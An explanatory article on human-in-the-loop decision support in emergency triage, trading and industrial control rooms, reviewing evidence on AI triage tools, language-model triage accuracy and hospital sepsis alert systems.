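# Human-in-the-loop decision support in hospital triage, trading and control rooms: where automation helps and where it fails

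## Decision support and the three workplaces

Decision support software informs, warns or advises a person making a decision. It is "human-in-the-loop" if a person must make or approve the decision before it takes effect. The term "decision support" is most common in medicine, where *The Basics*, a US government page on health computing, defines it as knowledge and person-specific information "intelligently filtered or presented at appropriate times". Its examples include computerised alerts and reminders, order sets, summaries of patient data and help with diagnosis. Trading firms, chemical plants and power-grid companies use similar software under other names, such as pre-trade checks and alarm systems.

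In hospital triage, trading and control rooms, a wrong or late decision can lead to deaths or large financial losses, and more data arrive than one person can read. Employers keep a person in charge partly because designers cannot foresee every case and partly because someone has to answer for the result. But that person may fail to catch the software's errors if he or she has no time to check its output, has nothing to check it against, or has stopped reading its warnings. The person's effectiveness as a safeguard therefore depends heavily on how the work is split between person and machine. Researchers disagree about whether software should recommend an answer at all or only select and order the information a person needs.

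### The four stages of automation

The usual vocabulary for this split comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). They distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system may be fully automatic at one stage and manual at the next. A bedside monitor, for example, automatically measures heart rate and compares it with a limit, but leaves the rest to the nurse. Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

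The model has a ten-level scale for the choosing stage. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. From level 7 up, the computer acts and at most informs the person afterwards. Strictly speaking, a person is in the loop only up to level 5, because at level 6 an operator who is busy with something else lets the action through without deciding anything.

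Information curation means selecting, ordering, filtering or summarising information without recommending a decision or action, and belongs to the gathering and analysing stages. A recommendation proposes a decision or action for the person to accept or reject, so it belongs to the choosing stage. Automatic action also covers the last stage.

| | Emergency department | Trading desk | Control room |
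|---|---|---|---|
| Information curation | Past diagnoses and abnormal results at the top of the triage screen | News about the firm's holdings, largest positions first | Alarm list in order of priority, with duplicates hidden |
| Recommendation | A proposed urgency level for the nurse to confirm | A proposal to sell a given number of shares | Advice to reduce the feed to a reactor |
| Automatic action | An infusion pump that stops when it detects air in the line | A program that splits a large order and sends the parts to exchanges | A relay that disconnects a power line when the current is too high |

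The categories in the table can overlap. The same statistical model could lie behind a screen that shows a 12% risk of intensive care, which is an analysis, and one that shows "level 2", which is a choice. An alert, a signal that something may need action, can be either, depending on whether it names the action. Curation also influences decisions, because a nurse or trader in a hurry may never reach the items the software ranked last.

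In the United States, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software qualifies. The software must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis of its advice independently. Software that gives a ranked list of treatment options can qualify, but software that gives a specific directive does not. However, the FDA says it will not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test may benefit from this leniency, but the same program may not if it predicts an event within the next 24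 hours. The FDA reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the software's advice.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who write from experience of complex process control, agree with an earlier critic that models like the four stages may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. The stages are still convenient for describing what a piece of software does, but they are a weaker guide to what will happen once people use it.

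### The triage nurse

All three jobs have a time budget, which is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment when action can still help. The software's calculation, the person's reading and checking, and the action itself must all fit within it. If software takes ten minutes to produce a better answer, the person has ten fewer minutes to check it and act.

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive at an emergency department. A nurse usually does this based on a short conversation, a look at the patient and some measurements. Under the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023), the assessment should generally take no more than two to five minutes.

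Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel conceived in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decision points, which the nurse takes in order:

- A. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, is level 1.
- B. A patient at high risk of deterioration, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2.
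- C. For everyone else the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take. Many means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Three different blood tests count as a single resource, because all are laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two.
- D. The nurse then looks at the vital signs. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92% is a reason to consider a more urgent level.

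Triage levels 1 and 2 indicate danger to the patient, while levels 3 to 5 mostly forecast workload, so a program that predicts the level is predicting a mixture of the two.

The American index sets no waiting times, but other scales do. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine sets maximum waits of 0, 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes for its five categories, measured to the start of assessment and treatment. *Anexo 1 Outros estilos de triagem internacionais* lists the Manchester system's limits as 0, 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes. These limits are the closest triage has to a published time budget. According to the RNZCGP's *Triage scale*, an older copy of the Australasian guideline, the first four limits are based on the assumption that longer delays may affect the patient's outcome, while the fifth is only a standard of service.

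Researchers cannot look up a patient's correct triage level afterwards, so they use later events instead. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones: critical care, deterioration, hospital admission and death. These events are known only hours or days later, often after the nurse's shift has ended, and they are imperfect measures of how urgent the case was. For example, a patient who arrives unconscious from low blood sugar is rightly level 1 but may go home the same day. Treatment also makes the events harder to interpret, because a patient who was ranked urgent and treated at once may never show the deterioration that would have confirmed the nurse's decision.

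Recorded triage levels don't always reflect the patient's condition. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign levels by the beds available instead, and colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade patients. Software trained on those records would learn this bias along with sound clinical judgment.

Undertriage is ranking a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, which delays treatment they need. Overtriage is ranking a patient as more urgent than warranted, which takes staff and beds from other people. A nurse can correct either error while the patient waits, but cannot recover the time already lost. The American index allows the level to be changed until a physician or other provider has evaluated the patient, provided the reason is recorded, and the Australasian policy calls for regular reassessment.

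### The trader

A trader buys and sells securities for a firm or its clients through an order system. The trader enters what to trade, whether to buy or sell, how much, and often the worst acceptable price. The system checks the order against limits on size, value and price. An order that breaks a limit triggers either a soft block, which is a warning the trader can override, or a hard block, which nobody at the desk can override. An order that passes goes to an exchange or, if it is large, to a program that feeds it into the market in small pieces.

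A trader can check an order before sending it for as long as the opportunity lasts, which may be seconds or most of a day. Once sent, an order in a busy market can find a buyer or seller in well under a second. By the time someone notices a mistake on the screen, part of the order has usually traded, and the trader can cancel only the rest. Most of the protection therefore comes from checks made before the order is sent.

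In trading, a mistyped quantity is obvious as soon as someone compares the order with what was intended, but it may take months to learn whether a correctly entered order was a good investment. Even then, luck makes the result hard to judge. Prices provide plenty of data for training software, but they come from people and programs reacting to one another, so a pattern can fade once enough of them trade on it.

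A completed trade is a contract, so a trader who wants to reverse it generally has to make the opposite trade at the current market price and bear the difference. Exchanges cancel some trades at clearly erroneous prices under their own rules, but a trader cannot count on this. Loss of money is in principle easier to repair than loss of life, but a large enough order moves prices for everyone else, and the firm cannot undo that.

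### The control-room operator

Operators in a chemical plant or a power-grid control centre see the physical system almost entirely through screens. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows near their set values, and the operator steps in when something drifts, fails or needs changing. In a plant that may mean closing a valve, starting a standby pump or shutting a unit down. Grid operators watch the balance of supply and demand, the voltage, and the load on each line. They also calculate what would happen if any one line or generator failed. They can switch lines in or out, ask power stations to change output and, as a last resort, cut customers off.

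Protective relays on a power grid act within fractions of a second, too fast for an operator to approve each action. The time operators have to respond typically ranges from a minute or two in a fast plant upset to perhaps half an hour for an overloaded grid line, because metal and fluids take time to heat up. Control-room alarms serve the same purpose as hospital alerts, but a single fault can disturb many connected measurements and set off an alarm for each, so the operator has to work out which fault caused them.

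Physical systems respond quickly to an operator's actions. If the operator opens a cooling valve, the temperature trend shows within seconds or minutes whether it helped. But the operator seldom learns whether an accident would have followed without the action. Serious accidents are also rare, so software has few real examples to train on and operators get little practice handling them. Both therefore depend heavily on simulators.

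Control room operators can reverse most single actions, such as closing a valve or changing a generator's output. Shutting down a plant is usually safe but expensive, and restarting it can take days. The irreversible decision is often to wait, because past a certain point a runaway reaction or a spreading blackout continues whatever the operator does.

### How many alerts are true

Software that warns people can miss a real case or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition for whom the software gives an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it gives none. The base rate is the share of all patients who have the condition. These three figures determine the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which is what a nurse who sees an alert wants to know.

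Take 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have a dangerous condition. That makes 200 ill patients and 9,800 others. With a sensitivity of 80%, the software gives 160 true alerts and misses 40 ill patients. With a specificity of 90%, it correctly passes over 8,820 of the others and gives false alerts for 980. The total is 1,140 alerts, and

positive predictive value = 160 / (160 + 980) ≈ 0.14.

Only 14% of the alerts are true, even though both of the software's headline figures make it sound accurate. This is because the base rate is low: so few patients have the condition that four-fifths of them are outnumbered by a tenth of the patients without it. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, the same software would produce 1,600 true alerts and 800 false ones, so 67% would be true. At a base rate of 0.2%, less than 2% would be true. A hospital that buys a program because of its results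 elsewhere may therefore find that a very different share of its alerts are true.

Most such programs produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alert. Suppose a higher threshold raises specificity to 99% and lowers sensitivity to 50%. There are now 100 true alerts and 98 false ones, but the software misses 100 ill patients instead of 40. Only a better score would reduce false alerts without missing more ill patients. Because performance depends on the threshold, Ashour and colleagues caution against the most common summary of performance, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures how well a score ranks ill patients above healthy ones across all thresholds, not how the software performs at the threshold a hospital uses.

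### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to overlook what the machine failed to detect, even when other available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which users follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which users fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. It also says that urgency makes the bias worse because users have too little time to consider other information.

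Alert fatigue is the opposite error, in which people respond less and less to alerts after many that needed no action. In the worked example, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right six times out of seven but would miss all 160 patients whom the software had correctly flagged. Despite relying too little on alerts, the same nurse might come to rely too much on their absence. That trust is justified on average, because only 40 of the 8,860 patients without an alert are ill, but errors of omission occur among those 40.

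Under the EU's AI Act, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias and disregard, override or reverse the output (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article does not mention the other error, alert fatigue. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes emergency patient triage, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page adds safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. For systems on that list, the duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. This is a looser requirement than a human in the loop, because a person who can override an output need not have approved it first.

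## Machine advice to triage nurses in three emergency departments

TriageGO is software that recommends a triage level to the nurse assessing a patient. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Radiometer, a medical device company, sells it. The nurse makes the final decision, so the program is at level 4 on the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, where the computer suggests one option. The main evidence on its effects is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025), which compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the 180 days before and after each department adopted it.

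### How TriageGO arrives at a level

The program works from things a triage nurse records anyway. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, list age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, active medical problems and five vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, temperature and systolic blood pressure. Algorithms fitted to each site turn these into three probabilities:

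- critical care, which means death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery, which means an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital for any reason.

The program recommends level 1 or 2 if the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold. For everyone else, it chooses among levels 3, 4 and 5 based on the probability of admission. These lower levels therefore mean something slightly different from those of the Emergency Severity Index, where the nurse counts the kinds of resource a visit will take. A patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray but will almost certainly go home is level 3 on the index, but the program would tend to recommend level 4 or 5 because admission is unlikely.

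Within seconds, the nurse's screen shows the recommended level and a plain-language explanation. The explanation uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. In an invented example with only two inputs, the average patient's risk of critical care is 2%. One patient's age alone would raise the estimate to 4%, the pulse alone would raise it to 5%, and both together raise it to 10%. Age adds 2 percentage points if it is counted first and 5 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5 points. Pulse adds 3 or 6 points, so its value is 4.5. The two values add up to the 8-point difference between this patient's risk and the average.

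A nurse can use such an explanation to catch a mistyped pulse or an old diagnosis that no longer matters. But it covers only the program's inputs, so it cannot show the nurse that something important is missing from them.

Nurses can accept the recommendation or enter a different triage level. They have to choose a level at that moment anyway, so the advice doesn't interrupt other work the way a ward alert does.

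### Before and after the tool

The distribution of triage levels changed considerably. The figures below come from Levin and colleagues, with levels 1 and 2 worked out by subtraction.

| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The share of all patients given a high-acuity label (level 1 or 2) fell from 27.3% to 24.9%, while the share of critical-care patients given one rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. Nurses still ranked 16.9% of critical-care patients at level 3 or below. Stricter use of urgent labels alone would have missed more of the critically ill, so either the sorting improved or the mix of patients changed.

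Nurses identified emergency surgery cases no better than before. This may be because a patient with, say, appendicitis can arrive with near-normal vital signs, and only a scan or a surgeon's examination reveals the need for an operation.

The largest change was among the least urgent patients. The number of patients assigned to levels 4 and 5 rose by 12,366, while total visits rose by only 7,840. Unless the mix of patients changed a great deal, nurses must have been giving these levels to people who would previously have been level 3. Part of that shift may reflect TriageGO's different definition of the lower levels. The shift still matters for patient flow, because departments often send level 4 and 5 patients to a fast-track area where they need no bed.

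Median time to the first care area fell from 12 to 8 minutes. Median length of stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjusting for other factors, Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Four minutes would matter to a patient who needs urgent treatment, but a department-wide median is poor evidence that the sickest patients gained, because it improves just as much when someone with a sprained ankle reaches the fast track sooner.

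### Weaknesses of the design

Taylor and colleagues did not randomise anything, so other changes between the two periods could account for some or all of the improvement. They compared 180 days with the next 180 days, which fall in different halves of the year. Levin and colleagues date the tool's introduction between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. For a department that started at either end of that range, the "before" period covers a winter and the "after" period a summer. For a department that started in May 2021, that winter also fell during the pandemic, when patient numbers and illnesses were unusual.

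The staggered start helps a little, because no single outside event can explain a change in all three departments. It doesn't rule out a seasonal pattern, or the effect of the training and attention that usually come with new software. Showing the recommendation only on randomly chosen days would have separated these explanations. All three departments also belong to the Yale New Haven health system, so the results may not apply to hospitals with different patients, staffing or records.

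The manufacturer funded the study and employed some of its authors. Levin and colleagues disclose that Levin and a fellow developer, Jeremiah Hinson, work for a subsidiary of Danaher, the group that owns Radiometer, and are entitled to royalties. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same tool, lists an affiliation with Beckman Coulter, also part of Danaher. These ties are a reason to want a replication by people with nothing to gain, though they don't make the figures wrong.

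Danaher also paid for the 2026 paper, an economic analysis. Levin and colleagues estimated that the departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most hospital costs are fixed, but by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Both estimates assume that the tool caused the 9.6% rise in visits, though Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors may have contributed.

A larger test of a similar idea may come from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, where the emergency physician Dana Sax and colleagues plan to introduce their own triage tool in 21 departments. According to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the team expects to show nurses a risk estimate for each outcome. That would be closer to analysis than to a recommendation.

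### Nurses who agreed and nurses who did not

Taylor and colleagues also found that nurses who often agreed with TriageGO did better than the tool alone, while nurses who seldom agreed did worse. A nurse who followed every recommendation would score the same as the tool, so those who beat it must have been right more often than wrong when they disagreed with it, at least on the measured outcomes. This is the best evidence in the study for continuing to let nurses overrule the tool.

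It would be a mistake to conclude that agreeing more often makes a nurse better. Skilled nurses will agree more with an accurate tool even if they never look at it. Suppose there are only two levels, urgent and not urgent. The tool is right with probability *t* and the nurse, judging independently, with probability *n*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = *tn* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *n*).

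If the tool is right 80% of the time, a nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with it in 74% of cases, and a nurse who is right 70% of the time will agree with it in 62%. High agreement can therefore reflect skill the nurse already had. If the less accurate nurse began to follow every recommendation, their accuracy would rise to the tool's 80%, still below the other nurse's 90%.

The record also does not include nurses' reasons for agreeing with the recommendation. One nurse may have reached the same level independently, while another may have accepted it to save time. Doctors are known to follow wrong advice from a language model. Asking nurses to enter a level before they see the recommendation would help to distinguish independent agreement from simple acceptance, but it would add some seconds per patient.

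The choice of outcomes also favours the tool, which is designed to predict them. The Emergency Severity Index lets nurses assign level 2 to a patient in severe pain. If that patient goes home after treatment, an evaluation based on later critical care counts the nurse's choice as overtriage, even though the nurse followed the rules.

### Predicting admissions at Mount Sinai

Few researchers have tested triage models on patients as they arrive. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, all of which used past records. Only five tested a model on data from outside the setting where it was developed. Only three reported calibration, which is whether about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Calibration matters for any tool that turns probabilities into triage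 levels, because probabilities that are too low lead to recommended levels that are not urgent enough.

The review missed a study that did collect predictions as patients arrived. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked 574 triage nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York a yes-or-no question: would each patient need admission? They compared the answers for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024 with the output of a model trained on about 1.8 million earlier visits. The study tested only prediction, and the model's output played no part in care.

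The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time, and the model did so 85.4% of the time with a threshold of 30% probability. These figures are less impressive than they sound because only about 19% of the patients were admitted, so always answering "no" would have been right 80.6% of the time. The positive predictive value is more informative. Patients were admitted in 52.2% of the cases where the nurses said "yes" and 60.6% of the cases where the model did. The model also identified more of the patients who were admitted, 70.8% compared with the nurses' 64.8%.

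Nover and colleagues then combined the two by counting the nurse's answer as a vote alongside the model's, this time with a threshold of 50%. The combination was right in 86.2% of cases and the model alone in 86.7%, so adding the nurses' predictions did not improve accuracy.

However, the "model alone" already included much of the nurses' judgement. Its inputs included their written notes and the urgency level they had chosen, which was one of the three strongest single predictors. The result therefore shows that an extra yes or no from the nurse added nothing to this information, not that the model would work without a nurse. Voting is also a crude way to combine predictions because it ignores how confident each prediction was. Nover and colleagues cite earlier work in which nurses who were confident of an admission outperformed a simple scoring tool. The researchers suggested letting nurses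 overrule the tool in those cases.

Admission is also an imperfect measure of urgency, because a patient with a broken hip needs a bed but can often wait. In Mount Sinai's records since 2019, about 35% of level 1 patients were not admitted, and half of all admissions were level 3 patients. A prediction of admission is therefore more useful for planning beds than for deciding whom to see first.

### Language models as triage raters

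Language models such as ChatGPT can read a triage note directly and need no training on a hospital's records. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. It compared the models' Emergency Severity Index levels with those that 25 emergency physicians had assigned in person.

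The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

| Model | Agreement with physicians |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 |
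| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 |
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 0.176 |

The abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 the same score as DeepSeek, but the detailed results give the lower figure shown here. All seven models tended towards overtriage. They were better at recognising which part of the body was affected than how serious the problem was. When choosing a clinic, Claude Sonnet 4 did well for eye patients but poorly for the "shock room" and "fast track", the two destinations that depend on severity.

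Newer models have since replaced all seven, and Nedos and colleagues used a single prompt without adapting it to any of them, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current, well-prepared system could do. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 cases from a Hong Kong hospital, first with a prompt alone and then with relevant sections of the local triage guidelines and similar past cases added. The additions raised exact agreement with expert nurses from 54.2% to 80.2% and cut overtriage from 28.8% to 12.7%. Undertriage was below 2% with and without them.

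Wong and Wong also compared the levels with what later happened to 226 of the patients. The prepared system ranked 124 of the 130 most serious cases as urgent, and the original triage nurses ranked 117 as urgent. The difference is seven patients at one hospital, but comparing the system with outcomes is more informative than measuring its agreement with nurses, because a system that copied the nurses could never outperform them.

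Even the version with a prompt alone reached a kappa of 0.80 in Hong Kong, far above any model in Greece. The experts who set the standard in Hong Kong worked from the same written notes as the model, while the Greek physicians had seen the patients. In a pilot at the Hong Kong hospital, Wong and Wong used the levels that staff had originally assigned as the standard, and the kappa for the prompt alone was only about 0.50. The pilot used different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the disagreement between models and clinicians comes from information missing from the written notes.

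Results are better when the task is easier. Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, describes a University of California, San Francisco study that used emergency records to ask GPT-4 which of two patients was the more severe case. It was right for 89% of 10,000 pairs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI triage emergency room patients?*, and for 88% of a smaller set on which physicians scored 86%. Ranking two patients is easier than triage, where a nurse has to decide whether a single patient can safely wait.

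### The Istanbul comparison

The most striking claim for AI triage is that it greatly reduces deaths. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three triage methods at one Istanbul hospital over 23 days in 2024, with 6,000 patients in each group. Nurses used either Infermedica, a commercial program that asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency category, or one of two conventional scales, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system. The program's maker features that figure in its sales material, which describes the study as independent.

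The study excluded patients with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment, for whom triage matters most. It is also unclear how patients came to be in each group. Boğa describes the allocation as stratified randomisation but also calls the design observational. The ethics approval was for an analysis of routine data and dates from June 2025, seven months after data collection ended.

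The groups also appear to differ. Boğa classified patients' condition by a common standard based on vital signs at arrival, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses. By that standard, 1,198 patients in the Manchester group were in poor condition, compared with 593 in the Infermedica group. If the classification was sound, the Manchester group was much sicker from the start. The standard's definition of "poor" also includes severely abnormal vital signs and a need for immediate intervention, which should have excluded these patients from the study.

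The text gives no death counts, but the confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. When deaths are a small share of each group, the squared standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is about

1/*a* + 1/*b*,

where *a* and *b* are the deaths in the two groups. For Infermedica against Manchester, the interval of 0.32 to 0.47 implies a squared standard error of about 0.0096. Together with the odds ratio of 0.39, that points to about 150 deaths with Infermedica and 370 with Manchester. The same calculation for the Emergency Severity Index gives about 300. Boğa adjusted the ratios for other factors, so these numbers could be some way off. But they imply more than 800 deaths among 18,000 patients, or nearly one in twenty, which is implausibly high for people selected because they were stable.

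An earlier paper adds to the doubts. *The effects of patient triage management strategies on clinical outcomes* (Boğa, 2025) compared the two conventional scales at the same hospital, in a period that may overlap with the later study. One table lists 59 deaths with the Emergency Severity Index and 170 with the Manchester system, while another lists 122 and 328 for the same groups. The 2026 paper has a similar inconsistency, since reviewers checked 300 charts per group for medical errors but the table reports errors out of 6,000. Until someone publishes the underlying data or repeats the comparison elsewhere, the 2026 result should carry very little weight.

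### What misleads algorithms at triage

Triage happens when the hospital knows least about the patient, before blood tests, scans and the doctor's examination. Patel, Cheetirala and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Adult Hospital Admission from Emergency Department Using Machine Learning*, built a model that could update its prediction at intervals between 30 and 150 minutes after arrival, as data accumulated. That may be soon enough to reserve a bed, but it is too late to decide who should be seen first.

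Past records can partly fill the gap. Nover and colleagues cite a study in which adding medical history to triage data raised the area under the curve for predicting admission from 0.88 to 0.93. Software has an advantage here because a nurse with a few minutes per patient cannot read years of notes. The advantage disappears when a patient has never visited the hospital before.

Many programs also depend heavily on the patient's own account. Infants and unconscious or confused patients cannot give one, and someone who speaks another language may manage only a few words. The main complaint may then be vague or missing. At Mount Sinai, about one visit in ten had an "unspecified" complaint. Vital signs help, but they can be normal early in a serious illness. Language models are also sensitive to wording. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*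 (2026), certain words in the input shifted the models' severity ratings whether the context was positive or negative.

A nurse can see that a patient is grey, sweating or struggling to finish a sentence, and may act on it without writing it down. In the Greek study, physicians could take every vital sign but left some undocumented, mostly for patients with clearly minor problems. A model trained on such records can learn to associate a missing blood pressure with good health. That association fails when a nurse on a crowded shift skips the measurement for someone who is seriously ill. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a paper on intensive care, describes a common practice with the same flaw, in which developers fill in missing test results with normal values, assuming that nobody ordered the test because nobody expected a problem.

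The training labels are a further problem because factors other than crowding also bias the levels nurses record. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* reports that nurses in one hospital network often gave Black and Hispanic patients less urgent levels for the same complaint. AHRQ reports that Black patients at Kaiser Permanente had 20% greater odds of mis-triage than white patients.

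TriageGO predicts patient outcomes rather than the triage levels nurses assign, but most of those outcomes are also decisions. Hospitals differ in their criteria for intensive care (*Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage*), and a doctor may be more willing to admit a patient who arrives with an urgent label. Because prompt treatment can prevent the outcome, a model may also learn that patients who usually receive it are at low risk and recommend that they wait. Once a tool is in use, its recommendations affect who gets prompt care, and therefore the records used to train the next version.

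## Automatic alerts for sepsis and cardiac arrest

Unlike a triage tool, which gives its advice once, some hospital software monitors patients for hours or days and alerts someone when a risk score passes a threshold. Much of it is designed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection and the body's response to it damage the organs. Sepsis accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

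Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, drugs that raise it. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which each hour of delay was associated with a significant rise in deaths. But the early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, also occur in many other illnesses. Treating everyone who has them would do harm, because antibiotics can cause bowel infections and encourage resistant bacteria. A doctor has a few hours to act, which is enough time to examine the patient and order a test if the alert comes before the doctor suspects sepsis.

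### Epic's sepsis models

Epic, an American software company, supplies the electronic records of 54% of US patients, according to its chief executive. The first version of its sepsis model calculated a risk score for each hospital patient every 20 minutes. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that when outside researchers tested the model in 2021, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Henry and colleagues give a positive predictive value of 2.4% for what appears to be the same model, counting alerts within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis.

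Researchers at the University of Michigan later found a likely reason. They used the model's existing scores for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, to measure how often a patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it. Chance would give 50%. The figure was 87% over the whole hospital stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

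The score was close to useless when doctors most needed it. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and often starts antibiotics, and both orders go into the record. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that the model's score reflected these orders, and so the doctor's own suspicion. Part of the drop may simply be because sepsis is harder for any model to detect before the patient is very ill.

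Even a correct sepsis alert can't speed up treatment that a doctor has already ordered. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, a conference abstract, covers 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis at a hospital that had built its own alert in Epic's software. For 22% of them, the alert appeared after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A count of true alerts would still include these patients. Overall, the alert did not shorten the time to an antibiotic order.

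Some evidence favors Epic's model. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients got antibiotics sooner and left hospital earlier when their doctors received the model's alerts. This is compatible with the Michigan result, because a doctor may suspect sepsis, order a culture and then turn to another patient, and a reminder at that point can still get the patient antibiotics sooner.

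Epic has since released a newer model. A 2026 study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, compared 86,884 stays at one health system from before clinicians could see the model's output with 14,254 stays from the four months afterwards. The study used statistical models trained on the earlier stays to estimate how many of the later patients would have died without the alerts. The expected death rate was 1.82%, and the actual rate was 1.21%. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, at 43.5% instead of 47.0%.

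The fall in deaths is too large for the software to explain convincingly. Deaths in the hospital fell by a third, and sepsis causes about a third of hospital deaths nationally, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death from sepsis. The later period, from late August to 26 December, also missed the worst of the winter, and recorded sepsis was less common in it. Changes in the patients or in other hospital practices probably account for much of the difference.

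### TREWS and the clinician's answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), as well as TriageGO. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 TREWS users. A doctor or other prescriber who gets a TREWS alert can open a page in the patient's record that shows the analysis behind it. The clinician then enters whether the patient has sepsis, which gives the hospital a record of who considered the alert and what they concluded.

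Henry and colleagues followed TREWS in five hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. It screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591. It flagged 82% of the 9,805 patients whom the researchers later classified as having sepsis. Clinicians entered a response for 89% of flagged patients, and within three hours for 73%. Clinicians had typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts from earlier systems. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

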